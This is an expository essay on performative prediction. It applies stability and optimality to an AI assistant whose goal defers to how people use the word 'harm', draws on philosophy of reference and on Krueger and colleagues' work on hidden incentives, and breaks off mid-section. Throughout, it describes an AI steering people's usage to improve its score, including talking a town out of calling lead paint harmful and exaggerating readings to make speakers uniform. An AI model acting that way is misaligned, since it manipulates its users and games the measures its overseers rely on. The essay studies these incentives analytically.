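# When an AI gains by changing how people use words: performative stability and performative optimality

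## Words as goals: how an AI can defer to usage and also change it

A *deferential goal term* is a word in an AI's goal whose content depends on how people use it, with no definition from the designer. For example, suppose a designer instructs an assistant to avoid harm, where "harm" covers whatever speakers of the language call harm. The assistant has to work out from what people say which acts they would call harmful, and then avoid those acts.

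If millions of speakers read the assistant's answers, some may pick up how it uses "harm", for example when it declines to write a cruel joke because the joke would do harm, or calls one diet harmful and another merely strict. The assistant then learns partly from speech it has shaped. It can reach agreement with its public by learning how they use the word, or by changing how they use it until their use is easier to predict or the word's standard is easier to meet. Research on this kind of loop comes mostly from *performative prediction*, a branch of machine learning. The older question of what gives a word its content belongs to the philosophy of language.

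### Why a designer might leave a word to its users

A written definition has to settle cases in advance, which is hard to do for ordinary words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam remarked in his essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that even "tree" has many borderline cases, and that the line between the clear cases and the borderline ones is itself fuzzy. "Harm" is harder to define, because it may or may not include an insult, a lost bet or a true diagnosis that a doctor delivers badly. Any list a designer writes today will also leave out the harms that people first notice in ten years. Speakers can deal with such cases as they come up.

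Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give an engineering version of the same reason. Ideally a designer would assign a value to every strategy an AI might follow and every side effect, but nobody can do this in real settings, so learning from human feedback is a promising substitute. Deferring to usage also looks more modest, because a company that defines "harm" for millions of users imposes its own view on them.

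The goals given to real AI systems depend on public usage to varying degrees. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because it has internalised good values, and not merely because Anthropic approves. The company evidently does not want "unethical" to mean whatever it disapproves of. The harm assistant's instruction, by contrast, leaves the meaning of "harm" entirely to speakers. This is an idealised case, but it makes the mechanism easier to see.

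### What gives a word its content

In the 1970s several philosophers argued that the content of a speaker's words depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. Putnam gave the example of gold, which many people wear and want to be real, though only a few can test it. The rest can use the word "gold" without being able to recognise the metal themselves, because they can rely on those few. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and said that some words, such as "chair", do not involve it. "Harm" seems to fall somewhere in between. A toxicologist can settle whether a dose damages the liver, but no profession settles whether a humiliating remark counts as harm.

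Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor corrects him, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then changes only the community. The patient has the same bodily history, feels the same pains, and has heard and spoken the same words, but doctors and dictionaries now also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. In that community, the patient's remark no longer expresses a belief about arthritis.

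The harm assistant is in the patient's position by design. Two identical copies of it, installed in communities that apply the word "harm" to different things, would have different goals even before either had learned anything about local speech. If one community changed how it used the word, its assistant's goal would change too, without anyone modifying the assistant.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke described how proper names keep their reference as they spread. Parents name a baby, and other people hear the name and pass it on "from link to link". A stranger at the far end of the chain who knows only that Feynman is some physicist still refers to Feynman by using the name. Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from.

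He also described a circularity that matters for any goal built on deference. Suppose everyone uses "Gödel" to mean the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness of arithmetic, a theorem of logic. Then no attribution can get started, because each depends on all the others, so some independent criterion is needed. The assistant could end up in a similar circle if it uses "harm" to mean whatever speakers call harm, while speakers, out of habit or trust, come to use the word for whatever the assistant calls harm. They avoid this only as long as enough people apply the word on grounds of their own.

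On a common reading of Putnam and Burge, ordinary speakers defer to experts in order to mean what the experts mean. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, point out that the word "deference" appears in neither text. They distinguish epistemic deference, which is giving high credence to what experts say about a subject, from semantic deference, which is wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to. The wearer of a gold ring needs only epistemic deference. Kripke's condition on intention is closer to semantic deference, but Cappelen and Deutsch hold that speakers can share a reference without even that. They argue that people who wrongly take a religious guru for the authority on arthritis still mean arthritis by "arthritis". A designer can choose to write semantic deference into a machine's goal terms whether or not human language works that way.

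The designer needs to be clear about whether the machine defers to usage or to reference. *Usage* is the pattern of cases to which speakers do and do not apply a word. *Reference* is what the word picks out in the world. Usage helps to fix reference, but usage can change while reference stays the same. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. An English speaker of 1750 might have called that liquid "water", because nobody could yet tell the difference. A century later, English speakers who knew chemistry would have refused. Usage had changed, but on Putnam's account "water" had referred to H2O all along, so the speaker of 1750 would have been mistaken. Reference can also change over time. Kripke observed that a causal chain may link the name "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, yet children who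 use the name today probably do not refer to him.

Suppose a town paints its nurseries with lead paint before anyone knows that lead is poisonous, and nobody calls the paint harmful. An assistant told to avoid "whatever speakers call harm" has a goal that follows usage, so it has no reason to object until people start calling the paint harmful. If its goal followed the word's reference instead, the paint would very plausibly have counted as harmful from the start, and an assistant that knew enough chemistry would have avoided it before usage changed. Whether a change in usage also changes reference is a separate and harder question.

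### The feedback loop

The assistant interprets the word "harm" based on how people use it. People see that interpretation in its answers, and some of them change how they use the word. The company then collects new speech and fits the next version to it, and the process repeats.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term *performativity* for the causal influence of a prediction on its own target. A weather forecast has no such effect on the weather. In their examples, a prediction can make itself more or less accurate. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a clip shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road draws drivers to it, and the road fills up. The assistant's broad use of the word "harm" could have either effect. Readers might copy it, or they might tire of the warnings and start keeping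 the word for more serious things.

Krueger and colleagues named the resulting change *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in a learner's data that the learner's own outputs cause. The data also shifts when a crash predictor trained on summer driving is used on snowy roads, but the predictor's outputs didn't cause that shift. Auto-induced shifts are not bad in themselves. A collision alarm that works makes collisions rarer and so makes its own warnings false, as its makers intended.

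The shift can happen because people change how they speak to the assistant. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story raises its perceived accuracy, and exposure to a reading of "harm" might work similarly, though that is an extrapolation. The shift can also happen because the audience changes. If blunt speakers find the assistant's caution annoying and leave, the speech it collects from its users will match its reading of "harm" more closely than before, even though nobody has changed their usage. The two kinds of change could look much alike in the company's data.

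Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a newly deployed model's error into the error it would make on the current data and the change in error caused by its deployment shifting the data. A model can lower its total error by reducing the first part, which they call learning, or the second, which they call steering. Applied to words, *tracking* means doing well by fitting existing usage, and *steering* means doing well by changing usage to something easier to predict or satisfy. A shift in usage that doesn't improve the assistant's score is not steering in this sense.

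An accuracy score alone can't show whether an assistant has learned how people use a word or changed how they use it. If one version of the assistant correctly predicts 80 in every 100 verdicts about harm and the next version predicts 95, it may have learned finer distinctions in the word's use, or its readers may have stopped making those distinctions. Krueger and colleagues regard the second kind of improvement, in news recommendation, as a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it as intended. They think the problem arises because the designer specified accuracy as the goal but also cared how the algorithm achieved it, which is difficult to encode in a performance metric.

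### Predicting a word and satisfying it

What an assistant gains by steering usage depends on what its objective rewards. Under a *predictive* objective, the assistant is rewarded for correctly predicting whether speakers will call a given act harm. If speakers split evenly over an act, such as telling a friend an unwelcome truth, no predictor without other information can do better than chance at guessing what the next speaker will say. If the assistant's answers led everyone to the same verdict, prediction would be trivial, whichever verdict it was. The assistant therefore gains from making usage uniform and the word's boundaries sharp, regardless of whether the word ends up broad or narrow.

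Other objectives reward an assistant for bringing about what a word names or, with "harm", for preventing it. The assistant then scores well when speakers do not call its acts harmful. Persuading everyone to call them harmful would ruin its score, so it gains when people use "harm" more narrowly. With a word of praise, it gains from broader use. An assistant told to do what people call fair, for example, benefits when they call more things fair. Disagreement may lower such an assistant's score only slightly, provided it can avoid the disputed acts altogether.

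The introduction to Krueger and colleagues' paper describes both possibilities. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can do better by making its users easier to predict. A system that learns from human feedback can do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Someone watching for steering would therefore look for a loss of variety in the first case and growing leniency in the second.

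The second sort of steering also relies on the gap between usage and reference. If an AI's score depends on what people call harm, the AI can improve it by persuading the town not to worry about lead paint. The same persuasion would not help if the score depended on what "harm" refers to and the reference stayed fixed, because the children would still be poisoned.

### Predictions that come true after people hear them

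If announcing a reading of a word changes how people use it, perhaps no announced reading can be right. Economists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin their history with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity and so influence the outcome it was meant to predict. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

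Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon with one about election forecasts that draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. Both papers showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome stays within bounds and changes continuously, without jumps, as the prediction changes.

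Suppose an assistant announces what share of speakers would call some act harm, and hearing the announcement may change that share. If the resulting share varies continuously with the announced share, at least one possible announcement will prove accurate. A square graph shows why, with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share as the height. The two shares are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because announcing 0 percent cannot produce a share below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal, because announcing 100 percent cannot produce a share above 100. An unbroken curve between those ends must touch the diagonal, and at that point the announced share is the one that results. For example, if 30 percent would call the act harm after an announcement of zero, and every two points added to the announcement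 add one point to the result, then an announcement of 60 percent produces 60 percent.

A correct announcement may not exist if people's usage jumps as the announced figure changes. If 80 percent call the act harm whenever the announced figure is below half, and 20 percent do whenever it is half or more, no announcement comes true. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found in a model with uncertainty that even for well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg later claimed only that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating predictions (*Predictability and Reflexivity*, 1986). There may also be several, because the curve of actual against announced usage can cross the diagonal more than once. Several different verdicts on the same act would then each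 come true if announced.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that to find a correct prediction, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know how the outcome responds to the announcement, including how far people will believe it. Each degree of belief has its own correct prediction. In his own model, when everyone acts as they expect others to act and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The same may hold for language, since people largely want to speak as others do. If so, a trusted assistant could announce whether a word covers an unsettled case and turn out to be right, even where a silent observer would have had nothing definite to predict.

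The 1954 papers were about predictions that match the outcome exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a machine-learning model may be unable to match every case. A model that fits the usage it produces as well as it can may therefore still have a higher error than another model that would produce different usage. For this reason, performative prediction distinguishes performatively stable models, which fit the data they produce at least as well as any other model would, from performatively optimal models, which have the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces.

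## Stability and optimality worked through for one word

Performative stability and performative optimality both come from *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt that founded the field. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the field in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, so the best model is the one with the lowest average loss on it. The 2020 paper replaces that distribution with a *distribution map*, a function that takes a deployed model and returns the distribution of data that results. For a word, the map takes an assistant's reading of the word and returns the usage that follows.

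### The definitions

The formulas need four symbols:

- θ (theta) stands for a model, or more exactly for the numbers that determine its predictions.
- Z is a data point. It consists of a case X, such as a cruel joke, and an outcome Y, such as one speaker's verdict on the joke.
- D(θ) is the distribution of data points once θ is in use. D itself is the distribution map.
- ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss of θ on one data point, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

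The *risk* of a model θ on the data that some model φ (phi) brings about is its average loss there. With E for the average,

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(φ).

A model's *performative risk* is its risk on the data that its own deployment brings about: PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the data that θₛ brings about:

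Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

The two conditions differ only in the data on the right-hand side. The first uses D(θₛ) for every model, and the second uses each model's own D(θ).

A company can therefore check stability with a single release. It collects the new data, fits the best model to them, and tests whether that model outperforms the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after a stable model's release show no better model, even if another model would do better on the data that followed its own release. Optimality is harder to certify, since the data from one release don't generally show how other models would perform if they were released. In game theory, the optimum corresponds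 to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first, anticipating the followers' response.

Under the distribution map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. That is a strong assumption for language, because people keep habits of speech after the source has gone. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a variant in which only part of the population responds in each period. If one model stays in place long enough, usage still ends up at D(θ), so the definitions still apply in the long run.

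### "Harm" with two kinds of borderline case

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast of how it will land. The same formulas can describe a word. Suppose that speakers disagree about whether cruel jokes and strict diets count as harm. Let X = +1 for a joke and X = −1 for a diet. The share of speakers who say "harm" is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

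and the assistant's reading, which is its prediction of that share, is

1/2 + θX.

Here μ (mu) is how far usage leans from an even split when the assistant has no influence. With μ = 0.2, 70% of speakers call the jokes harm and 30% call the diets harm. The number θ is how far the assistant's reading leans in the same direction. A larger θ raises its reading of jokes and lowers its reading of diets by the same amount, which sharpens the word's boundary without broadening the word. The influence strength ε (epsilon) is how much usage moves when the reading moves by one unit. With ε = 0.2, raising the assistant's reading of jokes by ten percentage points raises the share of speakers who call them harm by two points.

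The assistant's task is to predict individual verdicts. Y is 1 if a speaker says "harm" and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between Y and the reading. If a share p of speakers say "harm" and the reading is q, the average loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part of the loss comes from disagreement among speakers. It is largest at an even split, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when everyone agrees. No reading can reduce it as long as usage stays the same. The second part comes from the gap between the reading and usage, and is zero when the assistant predicts the share exactly. If 70% of speakers use the word one way and the reading is also 70%, the second part is zero and the loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

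In this example, the assistant changes only the verdicts, not the mix of jokes and diets. The verdict on each case depends only on how the assistant reads that case. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such settings *outcome performativity* and treat them as a much easier special case. In real speech, though, people who hear an assistant call jokes harmful might also start to use the word more freely about diets.

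### Retraining leads to the stable model

When the company retrains, it fits a new model to the usage that the last one brought about. The new model can't change the disagreement already present in those data, so the best it can do is bring the misfit to zero. If the last model was θₖ, the next one is therefore

θₖ₊₁ = μ + εθₖ.

Suppose the first model fits speech from before the assistant existed, so that θ = 0.20 and the reading of jokes is 70%. Once people have heard it, 74% of them call the jokes harm. The second model has θ = 0.24, which moves speakers to 74.8%, and the third has θ = 0.248. The sequence approaches 0.25. A stable model is one that retraining returns unchanged, so it satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives

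θₛ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

At that point, the assistant's reading of the word and people's usage are both 75% jokes and 25% diets. The assistant is right about how people use the word, although they would use it a little differently without the assistant.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if three conditions hold and the influence is weak enough. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, meaning that the data from two models differ by at most ε times the difference between the models. The difference in data is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in θ by at least γ (gamma). It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β (beta) for each unit of change in the data or the model.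 If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the distance at the start.

The proof compares two deployed models that differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. The best fit to each set of data lies where the slope is zero, and the loss curves upwards by at least γ, so the two best fits are at most εβ/γ apart. Retraining thus turns a gap of one unit into a gap of at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below one, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed point theorem exactly one model is unchanged by retraining.

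For the word "harm", β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Each round of retraining cuts the distance from the stable model to a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. The proof assumes that the company sees the whole distribution of usage each time. If the company sees only a sample, retraining still ends up close to the stable model, provided that each sample is large enough and the limit on influence is somewhat stricter.

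Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. One of their examples is an extreme form of the earlier case in which usage jumps at an announced figure of one half. Here the share who say "harm" falls from 100% to zero at that point. Retraining then alternates forever between readings of 0% and 100%, and is completely wrong each time. No model is stable, but a reading of exactly 50% is optimal, with a loss of 0.25.

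### Why the optimal model overstates usage

To find the optimum, both parts of the loss have to change with θ. The disagreement part becomes 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², and the misfit becomes (μ + εθ − θ)². Adding them gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Its slope is zero at

θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6 = 0.333.

The optimal assistant gives a figure of 83.3% for jokes, and speakers end up at 76.7%. For diets, it gives 16.7%, and speakers end up at 23.3%. The assistant is wrong about usage by almost seven points in each case, yet its performative risk is 0.1833, lower than the stable model's 0.1875.

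The exaggeration lowers the loss because it makes speakers more uniform. At the stable model, the misfit is zero and the whole loss of 0.1875 comes from disagreement. At the optimum, disagreement contributes only 0.1789, and the misfit adds 0.0044. Optimising therefore trades some error about the share of speakers for individual verdicts that are easier to predict. Near the stable model, a small exaggeration adds very little misfit, because the misfit grows with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit grows in direct proportion to it. At θ = 0.333, any further exaggeration would increase the misfit by more than it reduced disagreement.

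A company that started with the optimal model and always deployed the best fit to its latest data would move away from the optimum. Fitting a new model to the usage that the optimal model produces gives θ = 0.267, with an apparent loss of 0.1789, which looks better than 0.1833. But once the new model is in use, speakers hear a milder reading and their usage becomes less uniform, so the loss rises to 0.186. Further retraining raises it to 0.1875 at the stable model.

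Influence can also be negative. Suppose ε = −0.2, so that the more confidently the assistant calls jokes harmful, the fewer people do. Retraining from 0.20 now overshoots, going to 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664 on its way to a stable value of 0.167. The optimum is lower, at 0.143, where the assistant's figure for jokes is 64.3% while 67.1% of speakers call them harmful. The assistant understates usage because a lower figure discourages fewer speakers from calling jokes harmful. This again leaves speakers more uniform than they would be at the stable model.

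The table gives the results for jokes at several influence strengths, with μ = 0.2 throughout.

| Influence strength ε | Stable reading (same as usage) | Optimal reading | Usage at the optimum | Risk of stable model | Risk of optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 66.7% | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.2222 | 0.2214 |
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2006 | 0.2000 |
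| 0.2 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |
| 0.3 | 78.6% | 100% | 85.0% | 0.1684 | 0.1500 |

At ε = 0.3, the optimal assistant treats every cruel joke as certain to be called harm, although 15% of speakers disagree. As influence weakens, the advantage of the optimum shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of ε, from 0.0042 at ε = 0.2 to about 0.000004 at ε = 0.01.

The drift under retraining also depends on how people respond. In the coin example, even an accurate reading pushes usage further from an even split. If speakers instead moved a fifth of the way from their own habit towards the assistant's reading, a reading of 70% would leave usage at 70%, and retraining would not change the reading. The optimum would still overstate usage, with a reading of 76.7% against actual usage of 71.3%. The exaggeration at the optimum therefore depends less on how people respond than the drift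 does.

### Learning, steering and performative power

The split between learning and steering can now be put in numbers. Let φ be the model in use today and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The learning term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the candidate's loss on today's usage. The steering term, in square brackets, is the change in that loss once usage has responded to the candidate. If the stable model is in use and the optimal one is the candidate, the learning term is 0.1944. This is higher than the stable model's 0.1875 because the candidate overstates today's usage. The steering term is −0.0111, which brings the total down to 0.1833, below 0.1875.

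A steering term can be negative without anyone intending it. The company fitted the first model in the retraining sequence only to existing usage. The model's loss was 0.21 on speech from before the assistant existed and 0.194 on speech after people had heard it, so the company gained 0.016 from the change in usage.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, asked how much a firm can gain by choosing a model for its effect on the data, compared with simply fitting the data it has. They define a firm's *performative power*, P, as the largest average change it can cause in people's data by any action open to it. In symbols, z(u) is the present data of a person u, z_f(u) is what that person's data would be if the firm took action f, and

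P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how far apart two data points are. Estimating P does not require knowing what the firm wants or why people respond. For example, Hardt and colleagues cite a finding that moving a search advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, about a fifth of the second slot's average. That gives a lower bound on the search firm's power over clicks.

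They then prove that a model fitted to data from any past deployment satisfies

PR(fitted model) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The proof uses the fact that any two models' data can differ by at most 2P, since each set is within P of the present data. The argument needs two such comparisons, one between the old data and the fitted model's data and one between the old data and the optimal model's data, and so the factor is four. If a company's assistant could change at most one verdict in 10,000, and L were 1, steering could not lower its loss by more than 0.0004.

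When influence is stronger, the bound can be too loose to be useful. From the stable model with ε = 0.2, the company can choose any reading of jokes from 50% to 100%, which moves usage by at most five points. P is therefore 0.05 and the bound is 0.2, which is more than the stable model's entire loss, while the actual gain is 0.0042. So low performative power rules out a large gain from steering, but a company with high power may still gain little.

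Performative power also depends on how many firms share the audience. Hardt and colleagues consider many firms with the same loss function whose influence is divided equally among them. Each takes account of its own effect on the data. As the number of firms grows, each one's effect shrinks and they approach a stable model. If they collude, they choose the optimum, just as a monopoly would. Applied to the word "harm", with n equal assistants whose influence averages out, the equilibrium is

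θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/n).

The reading of jokes is 83.3% with one assistant, 78.6% with two, and 75.6% with ten, which is close to the stable figure of 75%. Competition removes most of the exaggeration, but usage still moves from 70% to about 75% because the assistants' combined influence is as strong as the single assistant's.

The same split applies to objectives other than prediction, as Hardt and colleagues point out, so it also covers an assistant that gains from a narrower use of "harm".

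### When the two concepts coincide

If deployment doesn't change the data, the stable and optimal models are the same, and both are what ordinary machine learning would find. In the coin example, Perdomo and colleagues show that the two coincide only when ε = 0. In other cases, they can coincide even when deployment changes the data, if the stable model has the lowest loss that any model could have on any data. For example, if the company scored its assistant only on the gap between the predicted share and the actual share, the stable model would have zero loss and would therefore also be optimal. The two models differ in the company's case because the assistant has to predict individual verdicts, and disagreement makes some error unavoidable.

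Perdomo and colleagues also show that, for a strongly convex loss, any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one. For "harm" at ε = 0.2, this bound is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that this limit is often too large to be reassuring. They construct a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk of all. The same can happen with the word "harm". Suppose speakers split evenly over both jokes and diets, so that μ = 0, and the influence strength is 0.6. Retraining converges to a reading of 50% for each, where the loss is 0.25. Every other reading has a lower loss, and the loss is lowest at the two extremes, where the assistant predicts that everyone calls jokes harm and nobody calls diets harm, or the reverse. At either extreme, 80% of speakers end up agreeing with the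 assistant, and the loss is 0.20.

### What it takes to find the optimum

Retraining can't find the optimum because it accounts for only one of the two ways θ affects the loss. Miller and colleagues make this point by splitting the slope of the performative risk into the change in loss from altering the model while the data stay fixed and the change that comes through the data. At the stable reading of 75%, the first part is zero, so retraining stops. The second part is −0.1, so a slightly higher reading would lower the loss. To use the second part, the company has to know how speakers would respond.

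The company could find out by trial. In the *derivative-free* approach, it releases slightly different models, measures the loss of each, and moves in the direction that lowers the loss. This works reliably if the performative risk is convex (its graph is a single bowl). Miller and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the distribution map, the risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. For "harm" the convexity limit is 0.5, which is why the case with ε = 0.6 had its best readings at the two ends. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of model parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about a hundred times as many samples.

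Their alternative is to model the response first. The company releases a range of models, estimates from the results how the data depend on θ, and then calculates the optimum without further releases. For the response rules they studied, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. With the word "harm" and no noise, two releases would be enough. If a reading of 70% leads to usage of 74%, and a reading of 80% to usage of 76%, then raising the reading by ten points raises usage by two. These figures give ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.2, so the formula puts the optimum at 83.3%.

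A single release could not show this. If the assistant's reading and usage are both 75%, speakers may have been at 75% all along, or the assistant may have moved them there from 70%. The best reading is 75% in the first case and 83.3% in the second. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the general problem, which arises because data from one model contain only one prediction for each case and so don't show what would have happened under a different prediction. A company that has retrained several times can better estimate its effect if it has kept its old readings and the usage that followed each one. In the earlier sequence, the reading rose from 70% to 74% and usage from 74% to 74.8%, which again gives ε = 0.2. Real usage also changes for other reasons, so the company would still have to separate its own effect from the rest, which would be easier if it varied the readings at random.

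A wrong estimate of the response can lead to a higher loss than ignoring the response. Suppose the company knows that μ = 0.2 but believes that ε is 0.3 when it is really 0.2. It would then choose a reading of 100% for jokes and have a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.1875 from plain retraining.

Miller and colleagues tested two ways of looking for the optimum in a credit-scoring simulator, where loan applicants adjust their details to suit the bank's model. When the model influenced applicants only weakly, both the trial-based method and the response model gave clearly more accurate classifiers than two forms of continual retraining. The response model needed a few thousand samples, while the trial-based method had not fully converged after a million. When the influence was very strong, the response model lost only a little accuracy, but the trial-based method failed to reach useful accuracy.

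The researchers wrote the applicants' response into the simulator themselves, in a form that suits the method. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map in the real world by deploying one model after another and observing the data each time. They note that doing so would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that the map would cover only the models someone had tried.

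## The view that a short-sighted learner leaves usage alone

In the worked example, the optimal assistant overstates how many people call cruel jokes harm, because the overstatement makes speakers more uniform. On one view, many learners would never arrive at such a reading because they are *myopic*, meaning that their score covers only the current step and gives no credit for effects on later data. Suppose a company adjusts its assistant each week to fit that week's verdicts about harm, and collects the verdicts before speakers hear the new reading. If 75% call the jokes harm, a reading of 83% makes this week's score worse. It would make next week's verdicts easier to predict, but this week's adjustment ignores next week's score, so training pushes the reading back towards 75%.

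The argument holds even for a capable learner that can predict exactly how speakers would respond to an exaggeration, because exaggerating would not improve its score. This makes myopia attractive to designers. Krueger and colleagues point out that by managing a learner's incentives, a designer can discourage a whole class of strategies, such as all those that manipulate people's preferences, without knowing what the strategies are.

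The view claims only that a short-sighted learner has no incentive to change usage. The learner may still change usage by accident, and it has no incentive to preserve it either. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to a learner that tries to keep people's preferences fixed, because preferences also change in response to good arguments and evidence. If the town with the lead paint learned that lead is poisonous, an assistant rewarded for keeping usage fixed would have a reason to stop people from calling the paint harmful. A short-sighted assistant would fit the new usage.

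### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

A designer may be wrong to think a learner is myopic, because the training method may give credit that the score alone does not. Krueger and colleagues therefore separate four questions about an incentive. Their example is a recommender that could do better by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The examples about "harm" here are adapted from theirs.

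- An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. If uniform speakers are easier to predict, an incentive to make speakers uniform is present, however the company trains its assistant.
- An incentive is *hidden* from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. This is the case for the assistant that the company fits each week to verdicts it has already collected.
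- An incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour under those conditions. Suppose the company runs twenty versions of the assistant in separate regions for three months and keeps the version with the best accuracy at the end. The comparison favours any version that has made its region's usage more uniform.
- An incentive is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. Even in the contest between regions, no version may happen to exaggerate, or exaggerating in a useful way may be too hard to learn.

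Hiding an incentive from a learner doesn't remove it. For instance, any model could improve its test score by memorising the test questions, and researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. It is risky for a designer to hide an incentive without realising it, because a change of method that looks harmless could then reveal it.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A learner that doesn't steer may lack capacity or training, or may not have found the strategy. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

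### A wrong prediction that pays one step later

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step and has no inputs. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² unless the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case its variance is zero.

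A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. At the next step, it removes the error of σ² on the first number. A learner that predicted this way at every step would have a lower total error whenever σ² was greater than 0.25. As with the exaggerated reading of jokes, a deliberate error makes the data less variable, but here the learner benefits one step later.

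Plain gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error, almost never took this route. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an automatic tuning method that trains many learners at once. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still adjusts itself only to reduce its current error, but the copying adds an outer loop of selection. Because the method copies predictions as well as settings, a learner that happens to predict above 0.5 can spread through the population directly.

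In large populations, learners trained this way often failed the test, even though their performance was still measured by prediction error. Failure was more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with large populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second unit test, an agent plays this game against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

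| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating is better if the discount factor, the weight that training gives to the next step's reward compared with the present one, is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set it to zero, so a myopic agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. For an assistant predicting how people use the word "harm", defecting would be like predicting today's usage as accurately as possible, and cooperating would be like accepting a worse score today to make tomorrow's usage easier to predict.

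Plain learners passed again, and those with population-based training and large populations often failed. Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms.

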